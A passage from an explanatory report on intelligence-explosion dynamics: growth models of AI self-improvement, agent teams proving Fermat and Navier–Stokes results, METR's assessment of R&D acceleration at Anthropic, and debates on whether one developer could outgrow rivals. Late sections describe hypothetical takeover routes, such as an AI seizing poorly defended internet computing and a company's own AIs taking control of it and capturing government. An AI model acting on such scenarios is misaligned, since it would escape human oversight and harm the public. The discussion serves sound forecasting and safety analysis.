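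A large enough speed-up also amounts to a gain in ability, because a team that does 300 years of one researcher's work in a year can solve problems that the researcher could not solve in a lifetime. In AI research, faster experiments can lead to a more capable next model. Brown did not rule out that teams of agents might speed up AI research threefold, though he does not expect a hundredfold gain soon.

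### A thousand agents on Fermat, ten thousand on Navier–Stokes

Two results from the autumn of 2026 made large teams of agents famous. In September, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents worked under one researcher for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using the language Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents did it again in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them.

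The second team was about nine times as fast, but it wrote only a third as many tokens. So roughly a factor of three came from needing less text and another factor of three from producing it faster. Only the faster production can come directly from having more agents working at once, and a threefold gain is small for an increase from dozens of agents to a thousand. The newer model and the 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) that the second team inherited from the first probably explain much of the reduction in text.

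The first attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and what remained. More agents would not have fixed that problem and might have made it worse. Columbia DAPLab (2026) credits the eventual success to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller ones needed to prove it. The second team succeeded with an ordinary shared database, although people had given it a list of 60 statements that outlined the proof.

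Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof, which made the work unusually easy to divide. The Navier–Stokes problem was still open. The question was whether the equations for fluid flow can develop a mathematical singularity, in which speeds grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that they can. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent one another 2.7 million messages. The work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

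Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do as much as one agent working for a century, so the number of agents clearly affected when the result came. Having many agents also let OpenAI try several approaches at once. Nobody knew whether the equations could break down, so some groups tried to prove that they could and others that they couldn't.

OpenAI's staff also helped by moving agents from other problems when Navier–Stokes began to look promising, and by using another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. They had started the project after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to be about a related result by Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster.

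The result still seems to be due mostly to the model, which was new, still in training, and much more capable than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI switched the agents to an improved version partway through. Earlier in the same project, fewer than 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to settle a related open question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The Navier–Stokes agents started from that result. Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of agent teams, gives teamwork less than 10% of the credit.

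His figure is a judgement, and nobody has measured the share. Using more agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues found that teams of a small model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost on four of eight tasks. To find out how much extra agents can compensate, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the new model, and then to 10,000 copies of an older one. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on Navier–Stokes, but that OpenAI had not run the comparison because it would cost too much.

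## Whether AI research can feed on itself

A team of AI agents that finds a cheaper way to run AI models can use it at once to run more agents, which can then look for further savings, whereas proving a theorem hardly helps a team prove the next one. An intelligence explosion depends on whether gains that feed back into research arrive faster than new ones become harder to find. Economists already had a model of these competing effects, and AI researchers have been trying to estimate its parameters.

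### The growth model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, builds on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time often try the same things, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by about 52%, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which was one of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting an explosion. If β is 0.4 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of *A* lowers the percentage growth rate by about 24%.

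With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth in this model always slows down. AI changes that because better software supplies more labour. Let *A* be the efficiency of a company's AI software and *C* its stock of chips. If AI does all the research, the labour available is *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If the company buys no more chips, software growth depends on the exponent, 1 + λ − β. When λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. When λ and β are equal, growth stays exponential. When β is larger, the percentage growth rate falls as the software improves.

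With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by 52%. But ideas have also become harder to find, which lowers it by 24%. Together these make growth about 15% faster, so the next doubling takes only 87% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the loop goes as follows:

| λ | β | Exponent | Second doubling takes | A thousandfold gain takes |
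|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20 years |

A loop that fades can still go a long way. A thousandfold gain in 20 years is about the pace of Moore's law.

Ord's exponent is easy to confuse with the "returns to research effort" of Chan and colleagues, because both papers use the letter *r*. Chan and colleagues define *r* as λ/β, which in the example is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, while Ord's exponent is 1.2. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β, but the ratio shows only whether the loop speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, the returns would still be 1.5, but the exponent would be only 1.1 and each doubling would take 93% as long as the last.

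The ratio is also easier to estimate. When a field's technology improves at a steady percentage rate, that rate equals the growth rate of its workforce multiplied by λ/β. So if the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, the returns, λ/β, are 1.5.

In this model, *A* measures how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, while the ability of each one stays the same. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that an explosion in intelligence itself still needs its own model. He regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making AI more intelligent. The best-developed mathematics of the intelligence explosion thus describes a growing research organisation rather than one mind that keeps getting cleverer.

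One consideration in the model favours fewer, faster minds. If the company used an efficiency gain to run the same researchers at twice the speed, they would duplicate no more of each other's work than before, so λ would be closer to 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 0.4, each doubling would take 66% as long as the last. But a researcher who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

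### How long each round takes

When the exponent is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency after a finite time. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, this happens after 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, because something would stop the process first. He also objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when AI development goes in rounds. In each round, someone designs a system, trains it and puts it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Yudkowsky had the same quantity in mind when he distinguished how long a round of reinvestment takes from how much it returns.

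If every round of improvement takes at least a day, a year has at most 365 of them. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large each gain is. A singularity in the mathematical sense needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. If AI takes over the work of speeding up computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then finish within four years.

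If successive rounds of self-improvement took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit and the singularity would never come. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. A loop that adds the same small gain every round can therefore reach a singularity if the rounds shorten fast enough. If they don't, even a loop that multiplies its abilities enormously in each round won't reach one.

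Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. He expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth might become a very steep exponential and eventually level off.

The loops Ord lists take anywhere from seconds to decades. Redesigning the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. A better method for a model's main training takes months to show results, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The scaffold loop is the closest to the old picture of a mind that rewrites itself, since a single agent could edit its own scaffold repeatedly, but he expects its gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model changes too. Changing the model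 requires a large training run, and making better chips requires factories, so most of the potential improvement is in loops that need something like a company to run them.

He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but if it continued in that pattern it would never reach infinity. The process could still be dangerous without an explosion, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

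### What past research suggests about returns

Chan and colleagues take their figures for returns to research effort from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which used historical data from three areas of AI research. The study's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

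Chan and colleagues average the three areas and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. Ord, like most economists, assumes that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way. The data support the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone, so one can keep the ratio and lower both numbers. The tenfold acceleration then takes about 23 months if λ is 1, and about three years if λ is 0.6. The loop still speeds up in both cases, but with a λ of 0.6 governments would have about twice as long to react.

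The ratio may also be too high. Computing power grew very quickly over the same period, so it may have produced some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour and grew at the same rate, half the progress would be due to computing power, and the returns to labour alone would be 0.6 to 0.95, below the threshold of 1. If computing power grew faster than the workforce, the returns to labour would be lower still.

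Other errors could push the estimates either way. Ho and Whitfill measured the research workforce by counting people who had published papers, which misses those in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. They also measured training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently finished models run. Most estimates leave out the large improvements made after a model's main training, so true returns could be higher. Chan and colleagues accept that returns must eventually fall below 1, since computing has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

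All these calculations assume that AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and others, which models what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They conclude that the productivity gains from AI had not reached that threshold, though gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

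Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, check its internal records for signs that AI R&D was accelerating. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

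The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to rank models by a single number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of progress had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

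The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR added Anthropic's latest internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump in the spring of 2026.

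METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level.

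Outsiders cannot check the guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reason is plausible, but the public has been given a number for the size of the acceleration and must rely almost entirely on METR's word for its cause.

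Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes other reasons for caution that METR listed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

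It gave almost no weight to the most dramatic figure, employees' estimate in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They answered the polls quickly, and an individual's productivity gain is different from the whole company's. METR (2026) had already found in experiments with software developers that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

METR also checked Anthropic's account of its own progress. Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already reached the threshold.

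A doubling of speed could be the start of an explosion, in which the loop keeps accelerating. It could also come from a company adding a great deal of AI labour to a loop with returns below 1, in which case the extra speed would fade unless the labour kept growing. The two cases look the same for the first year or so.

METR's findings also fit a research organisation speeding up its work with AI much better than they fit a self-improving mind. People still ran the research at Anthropic and used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

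### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. He estimated that the self-improvement loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. There was also no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

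METR's report, published two months later, counts against only the last of these. Naam could reasonably reply that a twofold gain, after AI had taken over most of the coding, is about what a weak feedback loop would produce.

His estimate of the shortfall is more useful as a description of 2026 than as a forecast. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that trend continues, a fivefold or tenfold gap could close quickly. But companies automate the easiest work first, and the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit the overall pace of research. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

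The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that research spending has grown so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

In terms of Ord's model, Garicano and Imas have evidence that β is above zero. Most people who expect an explosion agree, since an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. The evidence is more threatening to their view if most of the rising cost is for chips. A company can replace expensive researchers with cheap copies of a model, but more copies won't reduce what it spends on chips.

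Computing power is probably the most serious obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Suppose a company tests ideas at a hundredth of the scale of its biggest model and has enough chips for 50 tests a month. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train the equivalent of a model twice as large, but each test has to double in scale too. It still gets 50 tests a month, and good ideas are rarer. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which Whitfill and Cheryl Wu conclude that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

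It is uncertain whether AI experiments must use large models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might learn to do this better. If it did, a company would learn more from each experiment with the same number of chips.

Training time is a separate limit. If each new generation of models needed a three-month training run, a company could produce at most four generations a year. If each were twice as productive as the last, productivity would grow 16-fold a year. That would be very fast by ordinary standards, but far too slow for anything like Yudkowsky's example of superintelligence within five seconds. Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

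Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice problems and learn from the ones they get right. But in biology, an AI system would often have to wait for living things to grow before it had new data to learn from.

These limits would restrict a solitary program more than a large organisation. An AI improving itself on a fixed set of machines could not buy more chips, run a laboratory or collect new data, while a company that sells AI services can use its revenue to do all three. If computing power is the main constraint, the speed of the loop will depend heavily on how fast factories and data centres can grow.

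### Cotra, Patel and the researchers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, thinks many people have underestimated it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up human researchers by far more.

Cotra reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Computing power did not start growing faster, so to double the overall pace, algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Since ideas also get used up faster, the labour needed today might be about ten times as much. Cotra compares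 this to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble", where ten days pass for each day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's employees reported. The agreement is suggestive, but METR considered those reports very weak evidence, and slightly different assumptions would change her result a lot.

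Her argument also supports the sceptics' case more than she suggests. If doubling the pace of progress took ten times as much labour, returns on labour diminish steeply, much as Naam says. Cotra's square root is equivalent to a λ of about 0.5, compared with the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. To double the pace again, Anthropic would need at least another tenfold increase in labour.

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least ninefold a year on the tasks researchers have studied, so a company could soon get far more AI labour from the chips it already has. Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, which would lead to better models sooner. What she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but Ord's work gives a reason not to extend a curve from one year of data.

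The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that AI could go from a fairly modest helper to a superhuman AI researcher as abruptly as it improved at mathematics. AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but it settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics that models do well, because much of it consists of searching very persistently for easy gains.

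The comparison with proof checking works well for parts of AI research. An agent can change a training program, run it and see at once whether it got faster. The comparison is weaker where a test takes weeks and thousands of chips, because checking a proof takes almost no time or computing power. A large model might also do well on every available test and still be worse at the work its developers care about.

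In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030. A sudden breakthrough in how models learn, of the kind Byrnes expects, would be the most likely way for a single system to drive its own improvement. Patel's comparison with mathematics doesn't require such a breakthrough, since the Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents.

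For a 2026 study, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see the newest models first but whose careers and shares depend on rapid progress. The interviews were in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

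More recent forecasts still differ, though less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-creator of *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil how likely they considered an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he gave an explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20%.

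## Whether one developer would outgrow the rest

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave dates for an intelligence explosion, but how many companies would take part is a separate question. If all the leading developers sped up together, perhaps none would get far ahead. Hanson made the economic case for this in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013; "foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson's argument does not depend on what minds are, and would apply even if intelligence were a single quantity and every AI were one unified mind.

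### Thousands of small insights

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. Good tools need a few key ideas, but they also need thousands of small insights, which usually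 come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson made the same point about cities in 2010. Land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised the city. Yet nobody, he argued, worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to enslave everyone else. Cities improve as people get many details right, and he thought minds do too, so no one could redesign intelligence all at once. Evans and colleagues also compare intelligence to a city, but they mean that it belongs to many minds.

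Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It is smaller if information leaks, if firms share technical standards, or if they need one another's products. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier leaps, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

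Hanson thought the dispute about AI depended on the relative importance of "architecture", a system's basic design, and "content", the many small, separable things it knows. If AIs improve mostly by adding content, and developers share standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A lone winner would need a long run of powerful design insights that nobody else found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but Hanson thought even that was far from enough to take over the world.

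Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected enormous change. He guessed that an economy of emulated brains might double in size every week to every month, compared with about every fifteen years at the time. He found it hardest to accept that the change would happen in one place.

### Would improvements stay at home?

Yudkowsky replied that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that see the same apple would each form their own internal concept of it, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. In 2008 a programmer could download a database of examples for a new AI system, but could not buy what another system had already learned and plug it in. Improvements to code would be just as hard to trade between AIs with different designs. Each AI's gains would therefore compound within that AI instead of spreading to others.

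Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge, because customers and companies benefit from common standards. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand so that many programs could use them. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc was hopeless and that an AI should learn for itself.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since systems that learned from raw data have far surpassed it. But Hanson was right about convergence, since nearly all large language models use variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers can also transfer much of what one model has learned to another by training the second on the first one's written answers, even if the two have quite different internals. The model that Kim and colleagues steered was trained this way on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The technical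 barrier that Yudkowsky described has proved low, so a developer that wants to keep its gains to itself has to rely on secrecy.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that computers, unlike ideas, are a resource that one user can deny to another. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet could then defend it against other AIs. Good ideas may leak to everyone, but a competitor without enough chips can make only limited use of them.

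In another reply, he conceded most of Hanson's argument. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs would not outrun each other than that they would not, as a group, outrun humans. People could not install the improvements that AIs traded among themselves, so humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. A competitive market of AIs might be no better for humans than a single winner, unless Hanson was right that the law would still protect human property.

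They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson noted that if a takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before.

### Services, tools and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which improvement is spread over many systems. He argued that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, such as designing a test or cleaning up data, which developers can automate one at a time. This lets AI technology improve AI technology without any system rewriting itself.

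He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It would be a large collection of specialised systems that could together perform any task, including developing new services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. No single system has to be generally intelligent if the collection can produce whatever skill is missing.

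In *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a future Google Translate that might know hundreds of languages and handle puns that work in several at once, but would still be a translation app with no goal of taking over the world. Drexler accepted that people would also build agents, but he regarded them as one kind of product. *Comprehensive AI services*, a reference page on an effective altruism forum, quotes him as denying that they are a "necessary engine of progress".

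The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued the opposite in 2016, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He gave two reasons why agents would outcompete tools. First, a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, which is slow and expensive if there are thousands of decisions to make. Second, agents should be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Developers who would rather build tools might therefore have to build agents to keep up with their competitors.

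Branwen has been right about demand. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. Four years on, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far" from what he had anticipated. Companies are indeed automating research task by task. But the same general model does many of those tasks, and very few companies can afford to train a leading one, so improvement is much less spread out than CAIS suggests.

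This dispute matters for safety, but we would learn little from resolving it about whether one developer would outgrow the rest, because one company could own Drexler's whole collection of services and a thousand rival companies could each run Branwen's agents.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the leading defender of a gradual takeoff after Hanson. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. If both are true, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds full AGI. The first project to do so will then face rivals that have nearly the same technology, in an economy that already depends on it.

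Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year during those four years, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained.

He also answered Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Natural selection did not favor skill at science or technology in chimpanzees, so they lacked abilities that might have been easy to add. Once those abilities became useful, progress was sudden. AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should leave fewer easy improvements for someone to find all at once.

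The history of technology mostly supports Christiano, who names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with slightly too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion at all. If AI has a similar threshold, weaker versions will not prepare anyone for what follows. Byrnes, for example, expects a new learning method to be unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

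Language models have so far followed Christiano's pattern. Several companies sold weaker versions for years before the models could do research. But he was mainly arguing against a sudden jump, and one company can still outgrow the others even if progress accelerates smoothly at all of them.

### How much a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. That lead could last for decades without becoming more decisive.

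Now suppose that capability feeds back into research, so that growth follows

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^1.5

where *A* is the leader's capability. This is Ord's equation with an exponent of 1.5. Let *A* be 1 at the start and *k* be 0.693 a year, which makes the initial growth rate the same as in the first case. The solution is *A*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *kt*/2)², and it gives these results:

| Time from the start | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
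|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.4 times |
| 2½ years | 56 | 10.6 | 5.3 times |

The follower is still six months behind, but much more progress now happens in six months. The leader's advantage would reach tenfold less than two months after the date in the last row. This is why Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all race more likely.

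The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the leader's advantage after two and a half years is only a factor of about 1.7. The formula gives infinite capability at about 2.9 years, and the largest advantages appear just before then, where the formula is least believable. If growth levels off before that point, the follower catches up.

The example also assumes that neither developer learns from the other. In practice, a follower can narrow the gap by reading published papers, hiring people who worked for the leader and studying its products.

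### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since that revolution began, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could probably have conquered everyone else. The best wooden warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete within about a decade. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

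No country pulled 30 years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to stop its inventions from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs took them abroad. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better, because it would have to keep secrets inside one organisation for a few years, whereas Britain had to keep them inside a whole economy for decades.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leading company has 300 that nobody else knows. The company is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months.

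Kokotajlo compared the race to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the acceleration came instead from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for research that everyone can use, the distance would grow only slightly and the gap in time would shrink dramatically. A company that produces only a small share of the world's progress would therefore lose most of its lead in time as that progress sped up.

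One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If a company needs to be three months ahead to win, faster progress everywhere makes winning harder. But if it needs five times the capability of its nearest rival, faster progress could make winning easier, provided the company makes much of that progress itself.

Kokotajlo came to think that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably win. He imagined it gaining control of the government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, without having to fight the US Army. In most of the cases he imagined, the company's own AIs would already have taken control of it. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company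 could.

A company that sells nothing in order to protect its ideas may run out of money for chips and lose to competitors that do sell. But AI companies can sell access to a model over the internet without revealing how they made it, much as Google has done with its search engine, and use the revenue to fund their secret research.

### The race in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and all three were using AI heavily in their own research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google says it does so in almost all work that involves writing code. So if AI is starting to speed up AI research, it is doing so at no fewer than three companies, which makes several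 winners more likely.

The gap is wider further down the ranking. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its index of model intelligence. Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October, scored 44, though Meta also had a stronger version. Index points do not convert neatly into months, but even a company as rich as Meta evidently found it hard to catch up.

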